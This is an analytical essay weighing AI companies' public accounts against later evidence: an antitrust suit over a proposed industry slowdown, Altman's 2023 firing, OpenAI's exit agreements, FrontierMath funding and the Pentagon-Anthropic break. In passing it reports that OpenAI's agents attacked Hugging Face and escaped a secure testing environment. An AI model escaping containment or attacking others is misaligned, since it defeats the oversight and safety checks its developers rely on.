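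The essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to do whatever other companies did. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some useful forms of this coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

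Altman answered within hours. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) quotes him as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and saying about the evaluators that "we will do the same". Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". Hassabis agreed too. On 14 September, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed several weeks of safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

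Only OpenAI confirmed these talks at first. Spokespeople for Anthropic and Google didn't immediately respond to questions, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. But Lehane's statement is easy to believe, because either company could have contradicted it and because potential plaintiffs could use it.

| Plus factor | Public evidence | Why it is weaker than it looks |
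|---|---|---|
| Acts against self-interest | Rivals in a race endorsed slowing down | An endorsement costs little, and a slower race could save them money |
| Motive | Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage" | Someone worried only about safety would also want rivals to slow down |
| Opportunity and communications | Several weeks of private contact | OpenAI described the subject as safety, and nobody has shown that the pace of development came up |
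| Abrupt change | Three chief executives and Hassabis backed a slowdown on one day | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI was already asking for regulation |

Action against self-interest is the hardest of these plus factors to assess. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow it. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch. If a company would profit from slowing down alone, slowing down is not against its interest, and this plus factor is absent. But a leader that would profit from everyone slowing down has a motive for an agreement. The same commercial facts can therefore support either side, depending on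 whether the company needs the others to slow down too in order to benefit.

The speed of the replies is also weaker evidence of an arrangement than it appears. A short post takes minutes to write, and people who had been discussing safety for weeks would have known roughly what they thought. Executives may have seen the essay before it came out, although there is no public evidence of that. The replies would have been stronger evidence if they had contained an unexpected detail that was not in the essay.

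### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California on 18 September, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Stan reports that they allege the four companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, and that they seek an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages, or three times their losses.

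The plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' statements, and have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as the acceptance. According to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they also trace the coordination to the July statement by AI companies' employees, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That wording helps the plaintiffs argue that no company would have slowed down alone.

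The case depends on whether the companies made commitments to one another about the pace of their products. The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Since a 1961 case about railroads, the Supreme Court has generally protected joint lobbying, even by companies that hope to hurt their competitors.

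Of the four precedents, *Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs most. A prominent company made a proposal to its rivals, each knew that the others had received it, and they responded favorably. Companies can also negotiate through public announcements. In 1992, the Justice Department accused eight airlines of bargaining through a shared fare database. An airline would post a future fare increase, wait to see whether the others matched it, and withdraw or change it if they did not. The airlines settled before trial.

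But the letter from Interstate Circuit contained exact terms, and the distributors carried them out. Neither Altman's reply nor Musk's, as Grech quotes them, contains a rate, a start date or any consequence for a company that speeds up again. Altman made a specific promise only about evaluators, and giving auditors access to a company does not obviously restrain trade. A limit on progress would be much more like a restraint of trade, but Altman and Musk endorsed it only in general terms. Altman's clear commitment on evaluators does not prove a commitment on pace.

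The companies' later behavior does not look much like a joint slowdown either. Ten days after the essay, OpenAI and Anthropic released competing models on the same afternoon. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training after its agents had escaped from a secure testing environment, which gave the company its own reason to pause. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described several new steps by Anthropic as "voluntary and unilateral", including a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model.

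A company facing this lawsuit would call its steps unilateral whether or not they were, so the phrase is weak evidence. Amodei's statement on 12 September that Anthropic was committing to evaluators "unilaterally" is stronger evidence, because he wrote it before anyone sued. The two companies also paused on different dates and in different ways, which counts against a detailed agreement, though less against a loose understanding that everybody should slow down somehow.

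The plaintiffs cite the waiver question as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and they treat going ahead without a waiver as proof of intent. But companies planning lawful talks would raise the same question if their lawyers were careful, and the legal risk was already public after Felstead's warning in June. A cartel would also be unlikely to ask for permission in public. Google's chief executive gave much better evidence of a guilty conscience when he avoided a "paper trail" about the recruiting agreements.

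If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement on pace, the companies may have trouble defending it. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se, meaning they don't consider any justification. Felstead explains that an agreement to stop developing and releasing products could be illegal per se.

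Even under the rule of reason, a judge might not accept safety as a benefit. In 1978, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead acknowledges that judges might see catastrophic risks from AI differently, because those risks fall mostly on people who are not the companies' customers.

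Felstead also describes a difficulty for anyone designing a slowdown. Companies will trust a joint pause only if it includes firm commitments, notifications, verification and consequences for cheating, but those same features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. They also help outside observers, because an effective slowdown pact should leave more traces than a vague one. The main exception is a pact so loose that it would hardly change what the companies do.

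The four companies didn't immediately comment on the lawsuit. The court seems not to have ruled by early December 2026, so the case was probably still at its first stage. Defendants who agree to skip formal delivery of a lawsuit have 60 days to respond, and judges often take months after that to decide whether a complaint may proceed. The public statements make this complaint stronger than the one in *Twombly*, where the plaintiffs could not identify any proposal or acceptance. But a judge could still conclude that the executives merely expressed the same opinion.

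### The dispute over antitrust exemptions

Amodei and OpenAI disagree about whether safety talks need special permission. Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies or at least issue a narrow waiver. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for a waiver and gave the example of airlines, which may share sensitive information to make flying safer.

Yildirim mentions a second precedent, from the Obama administration. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks. They reasoned that technical details of an attack are very different from information about prices or business plans. Some experts think the same guidance covers AI safety talks.

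These precedents support part of what the companies want to do. When airlines exchange reports of near misses, each can still run as many flights as it likes, whereas an agreement to fly less often for safety would restrict that choice. Similarly, OpenAI could probably tell Anthropic how its agents had escaped from a test, but neither precedent would cover a promise to postpone the next model. Amodei and Lehane may therefore both be right, if Lehane meant only the exchange of safety information and Amodei meant limits on pace.

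Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accuses the largest AI companies of using fear to control the rules for everyone else, and calls the result "a cartel by another name". Cohere competes with these companies and would gain if officials rejected their proposals. Gomez may still be right, but we would expect him to object whether or not there was a cartel, so his objection is weak evidence of one.

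FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has no such commercial interest. He said that "alarm bells" go off when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because regulation can keep new competitors out. His suspicion is reasonable in general, since established companies have often benefited from rules that newcomers couldn't afford to follow. But the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills OpenAI supports, would require only the top AI companies to allow independent audits, so a small competitor would be exempt, at least until it grew. Ferguson was also serving under a president who strongly opposed new AI regulation, so his skepticism is less surprising than it would have been from an official whose government favored it.

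*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. Other senators were more open to the idea. In July, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced a bill to let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. By mid-September, it had become part of an annual defense bill, according to Bloomberg's source.

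The Banks-Schiff bill would not settle the main question in *Buist*, because sharing information about a threat is not the same as agreeing to develop models more slowly. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach certain dangerous capabilities. The law would give their pauses a common cause, so they would not need an agreement. An outsider who saw several companies pause in the same week could check whether their models had reached the legal limit.

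### Legal standards for a forecaster

A forecaster can use several of these legal tests with little change. The most useful is whether each company would have made the move if it had expected its rivals not to, which separates the Texas distributors from those in Baltimore. It also helps to first consider chance, common causes and interdependence, which the *Twombly* footnote lists. Under *Matsushita*, a claimed plot that makes no economic sense needs better evidence. A forecaster can also draw the inference from silence used in *Interstate Circuit*, with the same limits as for any other missing denial.

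Other standards exist because lawsuits are expensive and mistaken verdicts can do harm. The justices in *Twombly* worried that companies would settle weak claims to avoid the cost of handing over millions of documents. In *Matsushita*, they worried that mistaken verdicts would discourage companies from cutting prices. Both are good reasons for courts to accept more missed conspiracies in return for fewer false alarms, but a forecaster who privately writes down a probability does neither kind of harm.

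A forecaster also doesn't need a threshold. In a civil trial, plaintiffs must show that an agreement is more likely than not. Suppose the prior probability of an agreement between Alder and Birch is 10%, and the evidence is four times as probable with an agreement as without one. The probability of an agreement is then about 31%. The companies should win in court, but a forecaster who rounded 31% down to zero would be badly wrong in almost a third of such cases.

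For the same reason, the outcome of a lawsuit can be much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that customers sue Alder and Birch, and that the prior probability of an agreement is 20%:

| Outcome | Assumption | Probability of an agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismisses the complaint | Judges dismiss 40% of such complaints when there is an agreement and 60% when there is not | 14% |
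| The plaintiffs read the internal messages and find nothing | They had a 70% chance of finding a real agreement | 7% |

Even the first row may exaggerate how informative a dismissal of *Buist* would be. On a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume the alleged facts are true and decide whether they could amount to an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs took those facts from public statements, which forecasters have already read, so a dismissal would provide a legal opinion but hardly any new evidence about what the companies said to each other in private. If the judge lets the case proceed, the internal messages from July to September would be far more informative than the ruling. A settlement would be hard to interpret, since companies facing treble damages sometimes pay to end a weak case.

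The legal line between tacit coordination and agreement may matter less to a forecaster than to a judge. Someone who wants to know whether Anthropic will keep delaying its models can ask whether Anthropic would still delay them if OpenAI sped up. If not, Anthropic's pace depends on OpenAI's, whether the two companies made a deal or are just watching each other. A deal might make the delay last longer, because the companies could discuss problems and check compliance. But the delay could also end suddenly if a court prohibited the deal.

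On the public evidence, the safety talks almost certainly happened, and the executives openly endorsed a slower pace. It seems unlikely that the companies committed to each other to keep to a particular pace, mainly because nobody has identified the terms and their later moves don't match. Internal messages that mentioned a schedule, or a complaint from one company that another had broken its word, would be good reasons to raise that estimate.

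## Company accounts checked against later documents

The companies in *Buist* may keep their internal messages private for years, but another lawsuit has already made many of OpenAI's files public. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company and Altman in 2024 over OpenAI's shift from a charity towards a business. OpenAI's board had fired Altman in November 2023, and he returned within a week. Witnesses in Musk's case had to explain the firing under oath, so we can compare their answers with what the board said at the time and with what outsiders guessed.

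### The week Altman was gone

On Friday 17 November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. More than 700 employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. By late Tuesday, Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

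OpenAI's board explained Altman's removal by saying he "was not consistently candid" with it, as Robison reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (2023). The announcement mentioned a "deliberative review process" but gave no examples of what Altman had said or hidden. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he never got a more specific explanation, according to GeekWire.

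Outsiders proposed at least four theories. The most dramatic was a secret technical breakthrough. In Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), two anonymous sources described a letter in which researchers warned the board of a discovery that could threaten humanity, involving a project called Q*, which could solve some grade-school math problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and its sources called it one of several factors in Altman's firing. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* summarized the story as saying the board had fired Altman to stop him from releasing a dangerous model. A threat to humanity also seemed big enough to explain such a big event, which is how proportionality bias would work.

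A second theory was that Microsoft had engineered the crisis to get OpenAI's staff without buying the company. A third blamed effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them fear that AI could destroy humanity. *Speculation* (Hacking, but Legal) quotes a *New York Times* report that the directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had ties to the movement. The fourth was that the board no longer trusted Altman, as it had said.

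### What came out

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

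OpenAI never published the full report, and the summary does not describe anything Altman allegedly misrepresented. The directors who commissioned the review had taken over as part of the deal for Altman's return, so they had a reason to want the matter closed. But WilmerHale's conclusion that the old board's public statement was accurate is easier to believe, because it was unfavorable to Altman.

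That statement's claim of a "deliberative review process" does look wrong. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted on a shortened timetable and without a full inquiry. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman, also called the process rushed. In this case, the board's claim about its motive held up better than its claim about its procedure, although claims about events are usually safer to believe.

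Toner gave examples in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that she denied any alarm over a technical advance, accused Altman of withholding information and sometimes lying, and said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* points out that this last claim is true but doesn't clearly show misconduct. The underlying model had been available for months, few people expected ChatGPT to be a sensation, and nobody has shown that Altman broke a rule about telling the board.

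*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's reconstruction, gives a more serious example. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his sworn testimony of 1 October 2025, adds that the independent directors asked him for evidence and that he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her claims with the people they concerned, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

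The memo is therefore very good evidence of what the directors had been told, but much weaker evidence that Altman lied. Murati's complaints and Sutskever's memo are also not independent of each other as evidence of dishonesty.

Murati has since given firsthand testimony in a recorded deposition, described in *OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe this was true. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

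All these witnesses had something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, Murati now runs a competing company, and Altman was a defendant. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so his evidence against Altman is harder to dismiss as self-serving. The witnesses disagree about whether Altman was dishonest, but they mostly agree that the directors had stopped trusting him. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner told the court there was "no one single cause". McCauley described several "buckets of concerns", including lies and resistance to oversight, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

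WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns did not cause the firing also needs careful reading. Sutskever's memo included the episode Murati described, about whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go through the safety board. The directors may not have thought the model itself was dangerous, but they did worry about whether Altman told the truth about safety reviews. An outsider who guessed that the firing was about safety was therefore partly right.

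KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 and that the judge accepted the verdict. But the claims concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, so the jury did not decide whether Altman had misled his board.

### A small plot and three larger theories

The directors did coordinate in secret. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He had discussed the idea with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He sent his memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he expected Altman to find a way to stop the discussions.

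The true explanation is therefore a conspiracy theory in Keeley's sense, because a small group acting in secret caused the event. But boards often plan in secret to dismiss a chief executive, and WilmerHale found that this board had acted within its powers. The events described in the testimony needed only five participants, four directors and Murati. In a deposition quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", so Murati may not have seen herself as a participant.

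The larger theories need more people, and the evidence for them is much thinner.

Nadella testified that he had no prior knowledge of the firing, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft was a defendant, so his denial alone would be weak evidence. But WilmerHale also found that the board gave key stakeholders no advance notice, and Sutskever's account of how the plan developed includes no role for Microsoft. The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft had a fallback plan to absorb OpenAI's staff within 24 hours of the firing. Microsoft would have had reason to make such a plan quickly even without prior knowledge, because the firing put its $13 billion investment in danger.

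Microsoft had a largely hidden influence on Altman's return. On 21 November, Altman and three Microsoft executives discussed candidates for the new board by text message. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. Altman proposed the three directors who would form the initial board and asked whether Microsoft could accept them. Microsoft's president thought one of them, Larry Summers, was too risky, but Summers got the seat anyway. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The texts do not show that Microsoft could veto a candidate.

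Sutskever's testimony gave some unexpected support to the theory about effective altruists. He testified that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He recalled Toner as the most supportive. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner publicly denied arranging the call with Anthropic and disputed his account of the other directors' views. Sutskever did not know which side approached the other first, but Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) had reported at the time that the board approached Amodei, who declined.

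During the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer also pointed out that Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Such chains are easy to find in a small field. If each person in AI had 50 close contacts, three links could reach up to 125,000 people.

A plot to hand OpenAI to Anthropic would have required contact before the firing, and no evidence of any has emerged. The merger talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles, which people planning a takeover would probably have considered earlier. Removing Altman also took four votes on a board of six. Toner and McCauley had only two, and Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone for a year, was "very unhappy" about the merger. The movement's ideas may well have influenced how Toner and McCauley voted, but that doesn't mean the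 movement planned anything.

The breakthrough theory held up worst against the later evidence. AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cites two people familiar with the board's thinking who said that no warning letter had reached it, and a source told The Verge the same. These sources may have been close to the directors, so they add less to Toner's denial than they seem to. Sutskever's timeline is better evidence against the theory, because if he had been considering the firing since at least late 2022, a discovery in autumn 2023 could at most have affected the date.

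### Scoring the early guesses

| Early guess | What later evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of trust | The directors thought Altman was misleading them | That they investigated thoroughly, or that every accusation was true |
| Secret breakthrough | Q* seems to have existed | That a letter reached the board or led to the firing |
| Microsoft manoeuvre | Microsoft helped to vet the new directors | That it caused the firing or knew of it beforehand |
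| Plot by effective altruists | Two of the four directors had ties to the movement, and merger talks with Anthropic followed | That anybody at Anthropic or elsewhere in the movement planned the firing |

Suppose we count a breakdown of trust as the correct answer and give each observer a Brier score, which here is the sum of the squared errors across the four possible answers, so lower is better. Someone who had put 70% on a breakdown of trust and 10% on each of the others would score 0.12. Someone who gave each theory 25% would score 0.75, and someone who put 70% on the breakthrough and 10% on each of the others would score 1.32. An observer who admitted to having no idea would therefore have easily beaten one who believed in the breakthrough, the most exciting story.

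Traders on the prediction market Manifold did fairly well at explaining Altman's firing. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) reported that, by 4 December 2023, most thought that Altman had manipulated the board to get rid of Toner and that Q* was real but had nothing to do with the firing. Sutskever later confirmed that he and Altman had discussed removing Toner. But Sutskever's doubts about Altman were much older than that dispute, so the traders seem to have mistaken the latest conflict for the whole cause. They also doubted a rumor that appears to have been about the merger talks, which did take place.

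Newspaper readers had a partial explanation even earlier. On 22 November, Willison (2023) linked to a *New York Times* report that the board had been feuding for over a year, and called it the first reporting to offer "a glimmer of an explanation".

The trusting reading scores best partly because the official account was vague. In a market on why the board fired Altman, one trader submitted the board's own phrase about candor, and the market's creator disqualified it. Someone who trusted the board's account on 17 November had its motive right, but could not have said what Altman had supposedly hidden or predicted his return within days.

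### The departure agreements

In the spring of 2024, several safety researchers left OpenAI and said very little publicly about why. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on control of future AI systems, resigned in mid-May. Some people guessed that the company had silenced its former employees. One former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already said he had refused to sign an agreement and expected to lose his equity as a result.

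On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit papers barred former employees from ever criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign could lose vested equity (shares in the company's profits that they had already earned), which for some was most of what they owned.

Altman responded the next day. He admitted that the papers had contained a provision about canceling equity, but said that OpenAI had never used it and that he had not known about it.

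Four days later, Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. Incorporation papers for the company that held employees' equity gave OpenAI broad powers to take it back, and Altman had signed them in April 2023. Other senior executives had signed exit letters that made the threat explicit, and some former employees had been given only a week to decide. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

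The signature shows that Altman had the chance to learn about the provision, but chief executives sign long legal documents without reading them. If he would have signed whether or not he knew about it, the signature is very weak evidence that he knew, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The papers are much stronger evidence of what the company knew, because several people had to write, approve and send them. Altman's other claim, that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity, has held up so far.

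So suspicious observers were right that contracts were keeping people quiet. Some also speculated that the contracts were hiding a particular danger, but no such secret came out when OpenAI lifted the restrictions. It was also a mistake to take the silence as a sign that all was well. Suppose that OpenAI had a serious problem, that five people who knew about it left, and that each had a 30% chance of speaking out if free to do so. All five would stay silent only 17% of the time, so their silence would be good evidence against a problem. If the agreements cut each person's chance of speaking out to 3%, all five would stay silent 86% of the time, and outsiders could learn almost nothing from it.

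### The funding of FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of very difficult math problems that it kept private so that AI companies could not train on them. The best models solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%.

The first version of Epoch's paper did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch added an acknowledgement on the day of the o3 announcement, but few people noticed until January 2025. That month, a LessWrong forum user complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu conceded that this was a mistake and said a contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and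 had promised only verbally not to train on them.

This is the only one of the three cases in which two organizations, Epoch and OpenAI, agreed to conceal their arrangement. It was an ordinary commercial contract under which OpenAI paid for a benchmark. Paying for a benchmark is not cheating, though many outsiders guessed that OpenAI had cheated.

In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, and it solved only about 10% of the problems. The drop from OpenAI's announced result does not confirm that OpenAI trained on the answers, because the announced result came from a different version of the model, which probably used more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. Training on the answers would also have tended to raise the public model's score, unless OpenAI had trained only the earlier version on them.

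A better test compares problems that OpenAI could see with problems that Epoch had held back. In early 2026, Epoch reported this comparison for a later model, GPT-5.2 Pro, on the benchmark's hardest level. The model solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to (18%) and 10 of the 20 that it did not (50%). A model that had memorized the answers should have shown the opposite pattern. The result can't rule out that o3 was trained on the benchmark, but it is evidence against the idea that OpenAI routinely trained its models on it.

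The suspicious outsiders were therefore right about the hidden funding and the access, but there is still no good evidence for the cheating they inferred from these. Outsiders who took FrontierMath for a fully independent test were wrong, and could have checked by emailing Epoch in early December to ask who paid for the problems. Epoch would have either answered or refused, and a refusal would also have been informative.

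### Why three cases don't give a rate

About half of the company accounts in these cases were misleading, but the share among all AI company accounts is probably lower. We know about these cases because somebody sued, leaked documents or complained, and people rarely do so when an official account is true and complete. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 official accounts are false, and that documents later become public for 20% of the false ones and 1% of the true ones. An observer would see 20 false accounts and nine true ones, and might conclude that companies mislead the public 69% of the time, when the real figure is 10%. The observer would also miss the 80 false accounts that nobody exposed.

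All three cases also involve OpenAI, which has attracted more reporters and lawsuits than most of its rivals, so they can't show whether OpenAI is less honest than Anthropic or Google DeepMind or only better documented.

A fairer test, instead of starting from scandals, would list every factual claim that OpenAI made in public in November 2023 and check each against the exhibits and testimony from Musk's lawsuit. Many claims would remain unchecked because the lawyers chose the exhibits to win a case, but the list would at least include statements that nobody had a reason to doubt.

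## Companies and governments moving in step

When a company deals with a government, outsiders can look for records on both sides, although the government can classify its own. Two sequences of events in 2026 left many such records. In the first, OpenAI announced a contract with the Pentagon within hours of President Trump's order to stop using products from its rival Anthropic. In the second, American AI companies accused Chinese developers of copying their models, and US security agencies later made the same accusation.

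### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model that the US military could use on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began asking Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Its negotiator was Emil Michael, an under secretary.

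Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026, and the best source for the dates is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Other dates come from the companies and the press:

| Date in 2026 | Event | How we know |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms into all of the department's AI contracts | Published memorandum |
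| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree | Sworn declaration by Anthropic's head of policy |
| 26 February | Anthropic publicly refuses, and Altman tells OpenAI's staff about talks with the Pentagon | Public statement and leaked memo |
| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Social media post |
| 27 February, by 10:12 p.m. | OpenAI announces its agreement | Time stamp on a news story |
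| 2 March | OpenAI adds limits on surveillance to its contract, and Michael calls Anthropic an unacceptable security threat in a memo | OpenAI's website and court record |
| 4 March | Michael emails Amodei that "we are very close here", and Anthropic receives a letter naming it a supply chain risk | Court record |

Nobody has published the date when OpenAI's talks began. Newser's *OpenAI Chief Jumps Into Pentagon-Anthropic AI Fray* (2026) describes a memo Altman sent to staff on 26 February, which the *Wall Street Journal* had seen, so the talks were under way by then. Altman later said OpenAI had planned to do only unclassified work until the talks accelerated that week, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. He added that officials were "genuinely surprised" that OpenAI would consider classified work.

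Michael's account, from a podcast summarized in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), starts earlier, after the American raid on Venezuela in early January. Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might cut off access, and realized that the Pentagon had no alternative. To get the "redundancy" he said he needed, he then contacted OpenAI, and the department also brought in Elon Musk's xAI and pursued Google.

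The two accounts are compatible if Michael had been asking for weeks before OpenAI showed interest. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company had stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready, but it gives no start date for the talks either. So the talks about classified work probably began between early January and 26 February, and became serious in the last week of that period.

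### Replacement, parallel talks or opportunism

Bloomberg Law published *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) about six and a half hours after Trump's post. OpenAI didn't have to negotiate a classified contract from scratch in that short time. Altman had told employees that afternoon that a deal was emerging, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026).

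Hegseth's deadline also makes the same-day announcement unremarkable. He had set the deadline three days earlier, and the press had covered it, so anyone negotiating with the Pentagon that week knew when Anthropic might lose its place. Trump posted 73 minutes before the deadline.

Hegseth's January memo applied to every AI contract, so all the suppliers faced the same demand, which helps explain why the Pentagon was talking to several companies. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) describes Michael as handling the negotiations with Anthropic and the other major AI firms. OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reports that officials had cleared both xAI and OpenAI for classified systems. If the Pentagon had wanted only to give OpenAI Anthropic's business, it would have had little reason to bring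 in xAI as well.

The contract was open coordination, since OpenAI announced it and published extracts. Some suspect there was also a secret promise, before 27 February, that OpenAI would take Anthropic's place. Hegseth's remark on 24 February that he "had many other vendors to choose from" fits such a promise, but negotiators also say such things when they have no firm alternative.

The surveillance terms are harder to explain. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Michael pushed for permission to collect and process commercial data about Americans, including location data, and that this was still a core issue on the last afternoon of talks with Anthropic. Three days later, OpenAI's revised contract prohibited deliberate surveillance of Americans using such data. Anthropic had reportedly sought similar guarantees (Fortune, 2026), so the Pentagon seems to have given OpenAI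 much of what it had just refused Anthropic.

There are innocent explanations for that too. OpenAI's terms prohibit only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, a limit that may be weaker than the one Anthropic wanted. Public criticism over the weekend may also have made OpenAI and the Pentagon more willing to change the contract. Michael sent Amodei what appears to be updated contract language on 4 March, so the Pentagon may have offered Anthropic the same wording.

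That email is the best evidence against a promise to replace Anthropic. Five days after the OpenAI deal, Michael was still trying to sign Anthropic and wrote that he was "running out of time". The Atlantic reported that on the morning of the break, his side had also been ready to drop phrases such as "as appropriate" that weakened its commitments. Suppose an observer put the probability of a secret promise at 20%, and thinks the email is four times as likely if there was no promise. The email then lowers the probability to about 6%. If the surveillance terms are twice as likely with a promise as without one, they raise it to about 11%.

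OpenAI's public position is weaker evidence against coordination. It opposed the supply chain label and asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company, but that was an easy position to take after winning the contract. The rushed drafting is stronger evidence, because a replacement planned since January would probably have had a more finished contract. OpenAI had to amend its contract within three days, and Caitlin Kalinowski, a robotics engineer who resigned over the deal, said the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons "deserved more deliberation than they got".

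Parallel negotiations are therefore the most likely explanation, and OpenAI probably also saw an opportunity and acted quickly. Altman said he wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies. That could also be true, since the same contract would serve both purposes.

### What the lawsuits revealed

On 27 August, the district court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Much of the judge's reasoning concerned the government's stated reason for acting, that Anthropic might sabotage its own software. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. In court, the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it.

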